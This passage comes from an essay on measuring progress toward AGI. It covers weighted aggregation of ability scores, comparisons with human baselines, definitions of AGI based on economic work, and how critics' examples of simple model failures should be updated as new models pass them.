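Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to the equal weights. A system with no ability to retain new information loses only 10 points, although many people would hesitate to call it generally intelligent. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) addresses this by combining the scores in a way that makes it harder for strengths to make up for weaknesses. If x₁ to x₁₀ are the scores for the ten abilities, the combined score is:

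((x₁ᵖ + x₂ᵖ + … + x₁₀ᵖ) / 10)^(1/p)

The number p controls how much a weakness matters. At p = 1, this is the ordinary average. As p gets smaller, the lowest scores have more influence. Suppose a model scores 100 percent on nine abilities and 10 percent on the tenth:

| Value of p | Combined score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 91% |
| Approaching 0 | 79% |
| −1 | 53% |

The model is the same in all three rows. We can't determine the right value of p mathematically, because it depends on how much unevenness we will accept in something we call general intelligence.

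*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes comparing models with a sample of people on ten faculties and reporting a profile. A system could score above the human median on all ten, but most people would not meet that standard, even though it is meant to match human intelligence. If scores on the faculties were independent, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on every one. They are correlated, so the real share is higher, but it is still less than half.

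OpenAI has long defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. EconoTimes notes that the company published no result for Astra on GDPval, OpenAI's own test of such work, and that the game scores don't show whether Astra meets the definition. Under this definition, miscounting mugs matters only if such mistakes make the model's work less useful.

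Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, are less concerned with a threshold. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think AI's effects on society will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. They see a "growing chasm" between models' performance on tasks with easily checked results and on open-ended ones. In their first tests of open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected leading agents' papers. Most of the simple failures show a different weakness, since they involve answers that are easy to check.

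### What happens when a new model passes

A failed question can support two claims. The first is about a particular model, for instance that GPT-5.4 often misses the need to bring an object along, and it doesn't apply to a later model that gets such questions right. The second is that all language models will have failures of this kind because of how they work. A new model that passes one test doesn't refute the second claim, because it may fail other questions, but someone has to find those questions.

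A model may pass a famous example only because its developers trained it on that example. ChatGPT learned to count the r's in "strawberry" and then failed on "cranberry", so its first success was weak evidence that it could count letters. New questions of the same type are a better test, and if a model answers those reliably too, its earlier failure should no longer count against it.

In *Does AI Already Have Human Level Intelligence?* (2026), a page of excerpts from their article, Chen and colleagues complain about "hypotheses that retreat before each new success". They think that critics keep moving on to new examples without giving up the general claim. The complaint is fair if a critic never says what would count as success, but less fair to someone who claims only that current models still make mistakes, and who updates the examples as the models change. To measure whether the mistakes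 are getting rarer, researchers could write everyday questions without checking them against a model first, and record how many they need before a new model fails one. If that number kept rising, the claim that such failures are unavoidable would become less plausible.

Critics can also commit to a prediction in advance. At the end of 2024, Marcus made a bet with the policy researcher Miles Brundage on whether AI would be able to do ten specified tasks. In September 2026, Marcus wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had done any of them. One task is to convert published mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check. Anthropic's model did this for Fermat's Last Theorem the same month, though the bet requires AI to handle arbitrary proofs. Most of the ten tasks are also hard for people, so the outcome will be better evidence of the upper limit of what models can do than of why they make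 simple mistakes.
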